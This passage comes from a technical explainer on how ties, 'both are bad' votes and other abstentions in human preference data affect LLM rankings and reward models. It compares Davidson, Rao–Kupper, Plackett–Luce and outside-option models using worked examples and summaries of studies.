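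Ignoring draws improved accuracy by an average of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. These gains are relative, and the absolute gains are small. For example, Bradley–Terry's accuracy on the search votes rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come simply from using fewer votes. Tang and colleagues also varied how readily the systems predicted a draw, and ignoring draw updates consistently gave the better trade-off between predicting draws and predicting winners.

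This result is good evidence against updating scores as if a draw were half a win, but weaker evidence that draws are unrelated to closeness. Half-wins shrink the gaps between scores even when ties depend on closeness as Davidson's model describes, whereas discarding ties leaves the gaps at their proper size. TrueSkill, which has a threshold for draws, gained least, as we would expect if the half-win rule is part of the problem. But Glicko-2 has no such threshold and gained almost as little, so comparing the systems doesn't settle whether the half-win rule is to blame.

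The second experiment tested the argument more directly. GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were more likely on the easiest queries (risk ratio 1.37, where 1 means no difference) and on the most objective ones (1.35). They were less likely on the most subjective queries, and the other ratings made no significant difference. The ratings come from a single model, and easy queries may differ from hard ones in other ways, such as length or topic.

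Tang and colleagues also sorted all 106,000 text votes by the gap between the two models' ratings. The risk ratio for a draw stayed close to 1 except in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps, where it fell only to between 0.89 and 0.96. They conclude that closeness hardly predicts draws. But the Davidson model also predicts a weak relationship when gaps are modest. In the table comparing the Davidson and Rao–Kupper models, doubling A's worth lowers Davidson's tie rate from 33% to 32%, and quadrupling it lowers the rate to 29%. A nearly flat relationship fits the Rao–Kupper model less well, since quadrupling A's worth in that model lowers the rate to 22%.

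The finding also seems to conflict with *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, which found more ties between nearly even models. This may be partly because the studies counted ties differently. Tang and colleagues probably counted "both are bad" votes as draws, since their draw rate of 30–40% is well above the 20.4% of ties in Ameli and colleagues' data but close to the share of Arena votes that name no winner. A visitor can reject two responses of very different quality, which would weaken any link between draws and how evenly matched the models are.

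### How well the tie models fit

Ameli and colleagues studied how accurately different models reproduce the numbers of wins, losses and ties. Their Arena data, from September 2024, covered 129 chatbots and 3,455 pairs. With one tie parameter for all pairs, both the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models had errors of more than 10% on ties.

A separate tie parameter for each pair would add thousands of parameters, some based on very few votes. Ameli and colleagues therefore calculated each pair's parameter from numbers assigned to the two chatbots. Each chatbot i has a short list of fitted numbers, g(i), and a list of fixed numbers, φ(i). The logarithm of the tie parameter for chatbots i and j is g(i)·φ(j) + g(j)·φ(i), where the dot means multiplying the lists term by term and adding the results. The model can then predict a higher tie rate in all comparisons involving a chatbot whose answers often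 lead to ties.

The table shows the average negative log-likelihood per vote, for which lower is better.

| Tie parameters | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| One for all pairs | 1.0095 | 1.0100 |
| 1 per chatbot | 1.0106 | 1.0077 |
| 10 per chatbot | 1.0055 | 1.0057 |
| 20 per chatbot | 1.0050 | 1.0052 |

Ameli and colleagues report that the richer models reduce errors on ties by two orders of magnitude. The improvement per vote is tiny but adds up over 1.37 million votes. For the Davidson model, one number per chatbot is clearly worthwhile even under the Bayesian information criterion, which strictly penalizes extra parameters. Going from 1 to 20 numbers per chatbot adds 2,451 parameters and isn't worthwhile under the same criterion. In the Rao–Kupper model, one number per chatbot fits slightly worse than a single shared threshold. This is possible because, with only one number per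 chatbot, the formula can't make all the pairs' thresholds equal.

With one shared parameter, the two classical models fit almost equally well, so there is little reason in these data to prefer one to the other. The choice also had little effect on the order. Rankings from all 30 of Ameli and colleagues' models were highly correlated, the top places were stable, and adding tie parameters changed the rankings less than allowing correlated noise in different chatbots' scores did. The reversal between A and B needed tie rates of 60% and 0%, with a single opponent. On Arena, chatbots had met about 54 others on average, so differences in tie rates between pairs probably largely even out.

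A third comparison seems to count against the Davidson model. Wainer (*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, 2022) compared machine-learning algorithms by how often one was more accurate than another on the same dataset. He counted a result as a tie when the difference was small relative to the variation between repeated tests. He compared the Davidson model with three simple rules: discarding ties, splitting them between the two algorithms (rounding halves up), and counting them as full wins for both.

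The Davidson model did far worse than the simple rules. In the largest test, with 16 algorithms and 132 datasets, 90% prediction intervals contained 85% of the actual win counts when Wainer discarded ties, 92% when he split them and 95% when he counted them as full wins, but only 38% when he used the Davidson model. That model also scored 4,730 on WAIC, a measure of expected predictive error for which lower is better, while the simple rules scored between 760 and 824. Wainer calls the result unexpected, since Davidson designed his model for ties.

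The WAIC scores don't compare the models fairly. As Ameli and colleagues explain for likelihoods, a model with ties has to predict three outcomes, while the Bradley–Terry model predicts two. Giving every outcome equal probability yields an average negative log-likelihood of log 2 (0.69) with two outcomes and log 3 (1.10) with three. On the Arena data, the Bradley–Terry model with half-wins scores 0.66 and the Davidson model 1.01, but this doesn't mean that the Bradley–Terry model is better. The simple rules also change or remove ties before fitting, so each model in Wainer's test was predicting different data.

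The prediction intervals are harder to dismiss, because they compare each model's predictions with the actual counts. Using a single tie parameter shared by all pairs may explain the result. Wainer's algorithms included three versions of gradient boosting, which probably tie with one another more often than equally strong algorithms of different kinds.

A mislabelled formula may also have affected the result. Wainer's paper gives the Davidson probability of a win among all outcomes but labels it as the probability of a win when there is no tie. If his software used the formula as labelled, two equally good algorithms could each have a one-in-three chance of winning an untied comparison, even though the two chances should add up to 1. That alone would make the predicted win counts too low. Either way, the result is weak evidence about human votes, because no person made these judgements and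 a numerical cut-off produced many of the ties.

The three studies can all be right. Tang and colleagues found that discarding ties can improve predictions of the next vote, and Ameli and colleagues found that a flexible tie model best describes how often ties occur. Developers who only want scores may not need to predict ties, but those who want to know how often users will see no difference between two assistants need a tie model, and one parameter for all pairs is unlikely to be enough.

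### Finding out what the ties mean

A developer can often learn what the ties mean by comparing A with C and B with C on the same prompts. If the same prompts produce ties in both comparisons, the prompts are probably causing them. If A ties with C on prompts where there is a clear winner between B and C, it is more likely that A and C are close in quality.

The developer can then use a separate tie parameter for each type of prompt rather than for each pair of assistants. Easy factual questions can have a high tie rate whichever assistants are being compared, and within each type of prompt a tie is still evidence that the assistants are close. If each pair has its own parameter, ties in the Davidson model provide no such evidence.

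Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, apply a similar idea to automated judges. A language model reads two texts, such as cover letters, and lists the features on which they differ. In the statistical model, the judge is more likely to omit a feature when the texts are close on it, but each feature also has its own baseline because the judge mentions some features more readily than others. The probability of omission has the same form as Davidson's tie probability with a separate tie parameter for each feature, but it falls faster as the texts differ more on the feature. Fitting the model to data shows how much of the omission is due to closeness and how much is due to the judge's habits.

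Asking people who report a tie which option they lean towards would also resolve the example, because A leads only if more than two thirds of them lean towards it. Comparing A with B directly would resolve it too. The Davidson model with separate parameters predicts odds of about 1.3 to 1 in favour of A, while the Rao–Kupper model predicts about 1.2 to 1 in favour of B. About 200 direct comparisons with a winner would usually be enough to tell which prediction is closer.

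The developer should also check whether all the judges had a tie button. If those comparing B with C had none, the absence of ties between B and C is not evidence of a large gap, but a model with one shared tie parameter would treat it as evidence. B's 70 wins would already include guesses by judges who saw no difference. If those guesses split evenly, counting each of A's ties as half a win would make the two assistants' scores comparable, and B would rank first.

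## Handling ties among three or more options

Suppose a judge ranks four explanations of inflation and reports "A first, B and C equal, D last". The judge may have found B and C equally good. Or the judge may prefer one of them, but the answer doesn't show which, perhaps because the form asked only for the best and worst explanations. *Estimating Preferences from Coarse Rankings* (Albagli, 2026) assumes that ties come from the design of the survey, not from indifference.

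A real tie is evidence that B and C are close. An unrecorded order isn't, so the two cases need different models.

### Adding up the possible orders

If the judge has an order that the answer leaves out, it is either A, B, C, D or A, C, B, D. With worths of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the Plackett–Luce model gives these orders probabilities of

4/8 × 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 and 4/8 × 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/12

Their sum, 5/24 or 20.8%, is the probability that A comes first and D last. Some descriptions of the method average the probabilities instead, which gives 10.4%. The fitted scores are the same either way, because the number of possible orders doesn't depend on the scores.

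The method assumes that a judge who prefers B is as likely to give this answer as one who prefers C. That is true if the form hides the order, but not if people who prefer C are more reluctant to say so.

When a tie for last place is treated as an unrecorded order, it adds nothing to the fit. If a judge ranks response A first and B and C equal, the probabilities of the two possible orders of B and C add up to 1, so the likelihood is the probability that A is picked first, which is 4/7.

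Adding up the orders one by one soon becomes slow, since n tied options have n! orders. For an unordered top group, Albagli proves that the sum equals a formula that van Ophem and colleagues published in 1999. To find the probability that A and B are the top two of A, B and C, we start from 1, subtract the chances that C beats A and that C beats B, and add back the chance that C beats both:

1 − 1/5 − 1/3 + 1/7 = 64/105

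This needs 2ⁿ terms instead of n!. For the nine unordered options in Khetan and Oh's example, that is 512 terms instead of 362,880.

### Approximations from survival analysis

Survival analysts, who study how long patients live or machines last, faced the same problem with ties. Their standard method, the Cox model, has a *partial likelihood* that uses only the order of deaths. At each death, the partial likelihood divides the dead patient's hazard, or risk of dying at that moment, by the total hazard of everyone alive just before. Replacing hazards with worths and deaths with picks gives the Plackett–Luce formula.

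Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, extends this connection to reward models and DPO and calls it relatively little known. Statisticians have used the connection for rankings since 1994, when Allison and Christakis showed how to fit ranking models with Cox regression software.

Two patients who die on the same day usually die at different moments, so the Cox model's usual methods for ties assume that the tied events have an unrecorded order. The full likelihood sums over every possible order, and two approximations to this sum are common. Breslow's method keeps every tied option in the choice set until the whole group has been picked. Efron's method subtracts the average worth of the tied options from the choice set's total worth after each pick within the group.

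In the example, B, C and D have a total worth of 4 once A is gone. The tied place then contributes the following to the likelihood, averaged over the two orders:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Average of 2/4 × 1/2 and 1/4 × 2/3 | 0.208 |
| Efron | 2/4 × 1/(4 − 1.5) | 0.200 |
| Breslow | 2/4 × 1/4 | 0.125 |

Efron's value is close to the exact one here, but errors in the fitted worths can be larger. For example, the 105 judges who named only the worst of A, B and C in effect gave an unordered top two, which was A and B for 64 judges, A and C for 30, and B and C for 11. From these answers, the exact method recovers the true worths of 4, 2 and 1. Efron's approximation gives 2.8, 2.1 and 1, and Breslow's gives 2.3, 1.8 and 1. This is an extreme case because every answer ties two of the three options. Both approximations work better when ties involve only a small part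 of the choice set.

Developers may use an approximation without meaning to. Stata's *cmrologit*, a command for fitting rankings, uses the exact method by default but switches to Efron's when the user asks for standard errors that allow for several rankings from the same judge. The developer can keep the exact method by resampling whole judges to estimate the standard errors. According to the manual, approximations are rarely needed to save time, because most people rank at most about 20 options.

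Albagli shows that the command can analyse answers that name a top three in no particular order, although the manual says it can't. The analyst enters the chosen options as tied.

### The Davidson–Luce model

If B and C really are equal in the judge's eyes, the model needs to give ties a probability of their own. The Davidson–Luce model, which Firth and colleagues introduced in 2019, extends Davidson's two-option model to larger choice sets. It gives a weight to every possible set of joint winners. For a set of t options, the weight is

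δₜ × (product of their worths)^(1/t)

The second factor is the geometric mean of the worths. The tie parameter δₜ depends only on the number of options in the tie, and δ₁ is 1, so a single winner's weight is its worth. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probabilities.

Suppose A, B and C have worths of 4, 2 and 1, δ₂ is 0.5, and three-way ties never happen. The total weight is about 10.12.

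| First place | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 4 | 39.5% |
| B alone | 2 | 19.8% |
| C alone | 1 | 9.9% |
| A and B | 0.5 × √8 = 1.41 | 14.0% |
| A and C | 0.5 × √4 = 1 | 9.9% |
| B and C | 0.5 × √2 = 0.71 | 7.0% |

To model a whole ranking, we apply the same rule at each stage. The judge picks one or more joint winners, sets them aside and chooses again from the rest.

### What carries over from two options

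Among outright wins, the odds still follow Luce's rule and are 4 to 2 to 1 in the table. Multiplying every worth by the same number still leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a tie of a given size is still most likely between equally good options. In the maximum-likelihood fit, each option's expected wins still equal its actual wins, counting a two-way tie as half a win and a three-way tie as a third. In a balanced tournament of three-way contests, the model therefore ranks the options in the same order as a league table that gives 6 points for an outright win, 3 for a two-way tie and 2 for a three-way tie.

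The points rule gives less credit for easy questions. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, included Davidson–Luce among 72 methods for ranking 20 language models on mathematics problems. All the models that solved a problem on a given attempt tied for first. Under the points rule, a model gets a full point for a problem that no other model solves, but only 1/19 of a point for one that 19 models solve. But the choice of method usually mattered little. With 80 attempts at each problem, the other methods' rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.95 with the ranking by plain accuracy, depending on the benchmark. Human preference data are rarely as plentiful or balanced.

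The same value of the tie parameter δ₂ implies more ties in larger choice sets, because there are more pairs that could tie. If δ₂ is 0.5 and there are no ties among three or more options, two equally good options tie 20% of the time. With three equally good options, two of them tie for first 33% of the time, and with nine, 67%. A developer who combines choice sets of different sizes should check that the actual tie rates rise in this way.

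Deleting an option leaves the probabilities for the others unchanged in the Plackett–Luce model, but not in the Davidson–Luce model. In the Davidson–Luce example, A and B tie 19.1% of the time when shown alone and 15.9% of the time in a full ranking with C. The developer therefore shouldn't delete options from tied rankings before fitting this model.

*Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (Henderson, 2022) develops a model that keeps this property. It gives each option an imaginary biased coin and ranks the options by how many flips each needs to get its first head. Options that need the same number tie. Because the coins are independent, deleting C doesn't affect A and B. The model also has fewer parameters than Davidson–Luce when there are more than two options.

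The drawback is that the strength of the options determines how often they tie. Two equally good options tie 82% of the time if each coin has a 90% chance of heads, but only 5% of the time if the chance is 10%. That may suit responses that are often flawless, since judges may find nothing to separate them. If poor responses tie more often, Henderson's reversed version, which ranks the options from most flips to fewest, fits better.

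### The PlackettLuce package

*Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) describes PlackettLuce, a free package that applies the Davidson–Luce model at every stage of a ranking. The package estimates a tie parameter for each size of tie up to the largest in the data and rules out larger ties. The number of possible sets of joint winners grows quickly with the number of options, and Henderson notes that ties of more than four options may take too much computation.

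By default, it keeps scores finite by adding half an imaginary win and half an imaginary loss for each option. It can report uncertainty in a form that doesn't depend on which option has a score of 0. It can also divide judges into groups, based on characteristics such as age or location, and estimate different worths for the options in each group.

The version of the package that Turner and colleagues describe accepts rankings of a subset of the options, but not answers that name only the top few of the options shown. Entering the unranked options as tied for last would make such answers usable, but the package would then treat those options as equally good.

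### What is lost by splitting into pairs

Many developers split rankings with ties into pairs and drop the tied pairs. "A first, B and C equal, D last" then becomes five pairs, and B and C are never compared. If B and C really are equal, this discards evidence that they are close.

Dropping ties also biases the other comparisons in rankings of three options, although it gives consistent scores under the two-option Davidson model. In the Davidson–Luce example, C ties with A for first place as often as it wins alone, and each of these ties counts as a full win for C over B. This favors weaker options, so the fitted worths of A, B and C are 3.3, 1.8 and 1 instead of 4, 2 and 1.

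The next table compares three treatments on two sets of answers. In the first set, judges name an unordered top two, as in the example with 105 judges. The second set contains full rankings with real ties, exactly as the Davidson–Luce model predicts when δ₂ is 0.5. The true worths are 4, 2 and 1 in both sets.

| Treatment | Fitted worths, unrecorded orders | Fitted worths, real ties |
|---|---|---|
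| Add up the possible orders | 4, 2, 1 | 3.1, 1.7, 1 |
| Davidson–Luce | 34, 4.6, 1 | 4, 2, 1 |
| Split into pairs, drop tied pairs | 5.8, 2.1, 1 | 3.3, 1.8, 1 |

Splitting overstates the gaps in worth when the order is unrecorded and understates them when the ties are real. The largest error comes from using Davidson–Luce on unrecorded orders. The model treats every unordered top two as a real tie, so it can fit the differences between the counts only with very large gaps in worth.

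Discarding answers that contain ties can change the ranking. Suppose 100 judges pick the best of A, B and C, with 40 choosing A, 30 choosing B and 30 calling B and C joint best. Without the ties, A leads B by 40 to 30. The Davidson–Luce model counts each of these ties as half a win for B, which puts B first by 45 to 40. Adding up the probabilities of the orders consistent with each answer also puts B first, because the 30 tied answers all place A last.

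Some evidence from language-model training suggests that keeping the whole answer helps. In *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) compared responses using automatic tests. One response beat another if it passed all the same tests and at least one more; otherwise the two had no order. The training loss added up the Plackett–Luce probabilities of every ranking consistent with these comparisons. In the coding experiments, with eight responses per prompt, calculating this loss added less than 0.1% to training time.

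Yamashita and colleagues compared this loss with DPO on all the ordered pairs. On short Python problems, the smaller of two models passed every test for 44.7% of problems when trained with the whole-answer loss and 39.7% when trained with pairs. For the larger model, the figures were 67.9% and 66.3%. On one test of following several instructions at once, the two methods scored 61.3% and 61.0%. The experiments used no human judgements, so they show that the exact sum is practical but not that it suits people's tied rankings.

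### Choosing a treatment

The developer can often choose a method based on what the form asked judges to do. If it asked for the top two, or for the best and worst, the developer should add up the probabilities of all the orders consistent with each answer. If it let judges order every response but also had a button for "equally good", Davidson–Luce is a reasonable starting point, especially if the developer wants to predict how often people will see no difference.

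Ties are harder to handle when the form lets judges give several responses the same rank without saying what this means. Some judges will do so because they find the responses equal, and others to avoid a tedious decision. Fitting the scores under each interpretation shows whether the order changes. If the developer needs a single set of scores, adding up the probabilities of the possible orders is the safer choice, since the table suggests that it does less damage when its assumption is wrong. For new data, the form can offer "equally good" and "not ranked" as separate answers.

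## Handling "none of these" and other abstentions

An *abstention* is any answer that names neither a preferred option nor a tie. Unlike a tie, it may not show how the responses compare. A judge may abstain because of the quality of the responses, a lack of knowledge or boredom, so the developer needs to know the reason before deciding how to use the answer.

### Four reasons to abstain

A judge who reads two explanations of inflation and picks neither may find both unacceptable, for example because both define inflation wrongly. An abstention for this reason is evidence about the responses, so the model should include it.

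Another judge may understand both responses but find that they can't be compared. For example, one might be a two-line definition and the other a story, when the prompt doesn't make clear which the user wanted. Abstaining in this case doesn't show that either response is bad, or that they are equally good.

A third judge may not know which explanation is right. The developer then learns something about the judge but almost nothing about the responses. If a judge skips the question without giving a reason, the developer can't tell which of these cases applies.

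| Reason | Treatment |
|---|---|
| All the responses are unacceptable | Treat "none of these" as one more option with its own score |
| The responses can't be compared | Leave the answer out of the scores or model it separately; tell judges what the response is for |
| The judge doesn't know | Give the question to a judge who does |
| The judge skipped the question | Treat the answer as missing; check whether skips cluster on certain prompts, responses or judges |

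### What developers have done with abstentions

Developers have mostly discarded abstentions. Christiano and colleagues let contractors rate two video clips as equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers kept the "equal" answers, giving each clip half the weight, and dropped the "incomparable" ones.

The button for incomparable clips read "can't tell". Contractors were to use it only if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate, so it combined the second and third reasons in the table. In one task, a simulated agent had to keep a pendulum upright, and contractors were told to expect many "can't tells" where the pendulum had gone off the side of the screen, so those abstentions depended on what the clips showed. Contractors could still decide some of these comparisons, because the instructions said to prefer a visible pendulum that hadn't fallen to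 one that was out of sight.

Later datasets have a label for rejecting both responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five annotators to compare each pair on a six-point scale from "much better" to "much worse". The scale had no "equal" option because the researchers wanted to discourage annotators from staying neutral. Annotators could instead choose "Neither response is valid" when both responses were so bad that picking the better one was pointless. The researchers excluded these labels. Annotators also skipped tasks they couldn't rate effectively. Together, the skips and exclusions left under 10% of the samples with fewer than three useful annotations.

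Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, kept the label but removed a whole sample if any annotator had used it. This rule removes a larger share of samples for difficult prompts. If each of five annotators independently has a 10% chance of using the label, 59% of samples survive. If the chance is 30%, only 17% do. The rule also removes more samples when more people judge each one. With three annotators instead of five, 34% would survive at the 30% rate.

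### When dropping abstentions biases the scores

Dropping abstentions doesn't distort the scores if the people who abstained would have split between the responses in the same proportions as those who chose. This assumption often fails when some prompts produce more abstentions than others. Suppose judges compare two assistants, A and B, on 100 easy prompts and 100 hard ones.

| | Prefer A | Prefer B | Both bad |
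|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Hard prompts | 12 | 28 | 60 |
| All prompts | 72 | 68 | 60 |

Without the rejections, A leads by 72 to 68. But B wins 70% of the choices on hard prompts. If the 60 rejections on those prompts had been forced choices and had split the same way, B would have led by 110 to 90. Dropping the rejections cuts the share of hard prompts in the data from half to 29%, which is enough to reverse the order.

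Judges can cause the same bias. If the first row came from 100 novices and the second from 100 experts with higher standards, dropping the rejections would remove most of the experts' responses. The developer can't detect either problem from the counts in the bottom row, so they need to fit the scores separately for each type of prompt or judge and then average them with weights chosen in advance.

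This correction still assumes that, within each group, people who rejected both responses have the same preferences as people who didn't. The developer can test this by asking a random sample of those who rejected both which response is less bad.

### Counting "both bad" as a tie

Some analysts keep the rejections but count them as ties. When Chen and colleagues calculated ratings from Chatbot Arena votes, they counted a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model, the same as an ordinary tie.

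To see what this does, suppose 100 judges compare two responses to one prompt, and another 100 compare two responses to a second prompt.

| | Prefer A | Prefer B | None | Odds for A, rejections dropped | Odds for A, rejections as half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 40 | 10 | 50 | 4 to 1 | 65 to 35 |
| Second prompt | 60 | 30 | 10 | 2 to 1 | 65 to 35 |

Counting each "none of these" as half a win for each response makes the two prompts look identical. Yet half the judges rejected both responses on the first prompt and only a tenth on the second, and the judges who did choose favoured A twice as strongly on the first. The rule assumes that a judge who dislikes both responses sees no difference between them, but answering "none of these" is not evidence of that.

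On a large leaderboard, the damage to the ranking may be small. Across 129 models, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.999 between their ratings and ratings based only on votes that named a winner. Closely rated models could still swap places despite that correlation, and it doesn't show whether reward margins on individual prompts are reliable.

### Abstention within a pair

If judges abstain because they can't compare two responses, a model can leave room for that inside the pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that A beats B and the probability that B beats A add up to 1. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, develop a theory in which the sum may be less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of abstaining. The probability that A wins is still an increasing function F of the difference between two scores, but F only has to satisfy

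F(z) + F(−z) ≤ 1

The Rao–Kupper formula leaves such a gap if we count its ties as abstentions. Some variants of DPO already subtract a constant called a margin, similar to the Rao–Kupper threshold, from the difference between the scores, and Zhou and colleagues argue that their theory covers these variants. The formula doesn't fit the theory exactly, because one of the theory's axioms says that nobody abstains between two copies of the same response. The two probabilities would then have to add up to 1 whenever the scores are equal, but with a threshold they add up to less.

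In this theory, the chance of abstaining depends only on the difference between the scores. It therefore predicts the same abstention rate for two excellent responses as for two dreadful ones with the same gap, so it can't represent a rejection of both. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their abstentions as local incomparability and distinguishing them from an option to reject everything. The theory also represents incomparability poorly, because a definition and a story may be much harder to compare than two definitions with the same gap in quality.

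The theory also doesn't use abstentions, because the training loss is still an average over pairs with a winner. The paper's small experiment compares the shapes of different losses and doesn't test abstention.

### "None of these" as an option with a score

When a person actually rejects every option, economists treat "none of these" as one more option in the choice set, called the *outside option*. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) applies this idea to reward models.

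The derivation starts from the random-utility model behind Luce's choice rule. Each response to a prompt has a score, and so does the option of rejecting them all. The score for rejection acts as the judge's threshold for that prompt. If every score, including the threshold, has independent Gumbel noise, Luce's rule gives the probability that the judge picks each response or rejects them all.

Only the differences between scores matter, so we can subtract the threshold from all of them. The outside option then has a score of 0 and a worth of 1. If R(i) is the score of response i after the subtraction,

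P(pick i) = exp(R(i)) / (1 + sum of exp(R(j)) over all the responses)

P(none) = 1 / (1 + sum of exp(R(j)) over all the responses)

Dividing the first probability by the second and taking the logarithm gives

R(i) = log(P(pick i) / P(none))

A response's score is therefore the log-odds that a judge picks it instead of rejecting everything. For the two prompts in the previous table, we can calculate the scores from the counts alone. A's score on the first prompt is log(40/50), or −0.22.

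| | Picks | Rejections | Score | Predicted acceptance if shown alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt, A | 40 | 50 | −0.22 | 44% |
| First prompt, B | 10 | 50 | −1.61 | 17% |
| Second prompt, A | 60 | 10 | 1.79 | 86% |
| Second prompt, B | 30 | 10 | 1.10 | 75% |

Within each prompt, the order and the gaps are the same as when we drop the rejections. A leads by 1.39 on the first prompt and 0.69 on the second, which correspond to odds of 4 to 1 and 2 to 1. Keeping the rejections adds a meaningful zero point. A positive score means that judges would accept the response more often than not if they saw it alone.

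Without a zero point, the developer could easily wrongly conclude that A is better on the first prompt, where judges usually turn it down, than on the second. Under the convention that scores average 0 within each prompt, A would score 0.69 on the first and 0.35 on the second. With the outside option, even the losing response on the second prompt scores higher than the winner on the first.

This compares each response with its prompt's threshold rather than comparing the quality of responses. Rho and Lee point out that judges may demand more from a factual question than from a request for a poem, so a good factual answer could score lower than a mediocre poem. The threshold also depends on the button's wording. "Neither response is valid", in the strict sense of HelpSteer2-Preference, would probably get fewer votes than "both are bad", so every score would be higher.

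A score near zero shouldn't be the only basis for a decision. The standard error of A's score on the first prompt is √(1/40 + 1/50), or 0.21, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.19, and the true score could be on either side of the threshold.

### Training a reward model with the outside option

The same formula works when a neural network produces the scores. If a judge picks a response, the loss is the usual softmax loss with an extra 1 inside the sum. If the judge rejects everything, the loss is

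loss = log(1 + sum of exp(R(j)) over all the responses)

A rejection pushes all the scores down, most strongly for the responses with the highest predicted probability of winning. If two responses both score 0, the loss from a rejection is log 3, or 1.10, and each score is pushed down with a strength of 1/3. Ordinary pairwise data can never lower both scores, because it always raises one response while lowering the other.

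When a judge picks A, the developer learns that A was acceptable to that judge but not whether B was. Rho and Lee therefore leave out the losing response when they test whether the network can tell acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. When a judge rejects all the responses shown, each one counts as unacceptable.

The number of rejections limits how reliably the zero point can be estimated. If 60 judges pick A, 39 pick B and one rejects both, A's score is log 60, or 4.09, with a standard error of about 1.0. The gap between A and B, 0.43, has a standard error of only 0.21. If nobody rejects both options, the fitted scores are infinite unless the developer adds a prior.

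Saha and Gaillard (2024), in *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Don't Repeat the Moves*, also treat "no choice" as an option with its own worth, in algorithms that choose which products to show a customer. They say that earlier algorithms in operations research assumed this worth is at least as large as that of any product, mainly because the proofs required it. In the example, the assumption would hold for the first prompt, with 50 rejections against 40 picks of A, but not for the second. Saha and Gaillard's algorithms drop the assumption. The first estimates each product's worth from its wins and losses against "no choice". A refined version can also use other products as reference points, which helps when customers rarely decline to choose.

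### Why the labels shouldn't be rebalanced

Machine-learning engineers often balance their data when one label is much more common than the others. Rho and Lee warn against doing this with rejections. If the developer deletes half of the 50 rejections on the first prompt, A's score becomes log(40/25), or 0.47, and B's becomes −0.92. The gap between them is still 1.39, but A moves from just below the threshold to well above it even though no judge changed an answer.

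Deleting half the rejections adds log 2, or about 0.69, to every score. A developer who recorded the deletion rate could subtract that amount. But if the rate varies between prompts, so does the error, and a network trained on the combined data could learn differences in deletion rate as if they were differences in quality.

Rho and Lee suggest using the share of rejections as a diagnostic. If the share is very high, the language model needs improvement before the comparisons will be of much use. If it is very low, the outside option adds little, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model may be enough.

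### A test on film reviews

Rho and Lee tested their method on *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes N responses and a reward model selects the one with the highest score. A reward model trained on ordinary pairs always selects a response, even when all N are bad. Sampling more responses raises the average quality of the one selected, but also gives the reward model more chances to overrate a bad one. On hard prompts, where nearly every response is unacceptable, the top-scoring response is therefore more likely to be an overrated one as N grows.

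Rho and Lee's experiment used a simulated judge instead of people. A small language model continued the openings of IMDB film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). For each pair of continuations, Rho and Lee gave the outside option of rejecting both a score of 0, added Gumbel noise to all three scores and recorded the highest total as the judge's choice. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

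The simulated judges were very noisy. They would reject two perfect continuations about 16% of the time and accept one of two completely negative ones about 42% of the time. The data also came from the same model that Rho and Lee then fitted, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when real judges depart from it.

With ordinary best-of-N sampling, the number of false acceptances (negative continuations to which the reward model gave a positive score) rose from 104 with one continuation to 210 with 32. Rho and Lee's alternative generates 16 continuations, stops if the best one passes a threshold, and otherwise generates 16 more. They tried a threshold of 0 to save time and a higher one to avoid mistakes.

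The threshold is higher because the best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than a single score. Rho and Lee measured the share of the reward model's scores on hard prompts that fell below 0, then set the threshold so that the best of N responses would fall below it equally often. For instance, if 95% of single responses score below 0, the threshold for 16 responses is the score that 99.7% of single responses fall below, because 0.997¹⁶ is about 0.95. In the experiment, the thresholds were 0.599 for 16 responses and 0.748 for 32.

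| Method | Good, accepted | Bad, accepted | Bad, rejected | Good, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 | 1,539 | 210 | 177 | 74 |
| Two batches of 16, higher threshold | 1,053 | 63 | 336 | 548 |
| Two batches of 16, threshold of 0 | 1,510 | 225 | 192 | 73 |

The higher threshold cut false acceptances by 70%, from 210 to 63. It also rejected 548 good continuations instead of 74, so the share of good ones it accepted fell from 95.4% to 65.7%. Part of the improvement came from accepting fewer continuations overall. Rejecting the same number at random would have cut false acceptances to about 134.

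The threshold of 0 cut the average time by over 22%, from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, but it produced 225 false acceptances, which was no improvement in reliability. A developer therefore can't get the reported improvements in speed and reliability at the same time.

All three methods used the same reward model, so the experiment shows what a developer can do with a zero point, but not whether the outside option is the best way to get one. A developer could also train on ordinary pairs and then set a threshold using a smaller set of responses that judges have marked as acceptable or not. Rho and Lee didn't compare the two approaches.

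### Do more responses make rejection less likely?

The outside-option model takes the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) from Luce's rule. This assumption is hard to believe when judges see many similar responses. Suppose every response to a prompt has a score of −2. The model predicts that a judge shown one response will reject it 88% of the time, but that a judge shown sixteen will reject them all only 32% of the time.

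The prediction falls so far because each response gets independent noise, and therefore a separate chance of pleasing the judge. But sixteen responses from one language model may all make the same mistake, and a judge who rejects one for that mistake will reject the others too. Rho and Lee accept IIA as a tolerable approximation for responses to a single prompt, but say closely related responses would need a different model of the noise.

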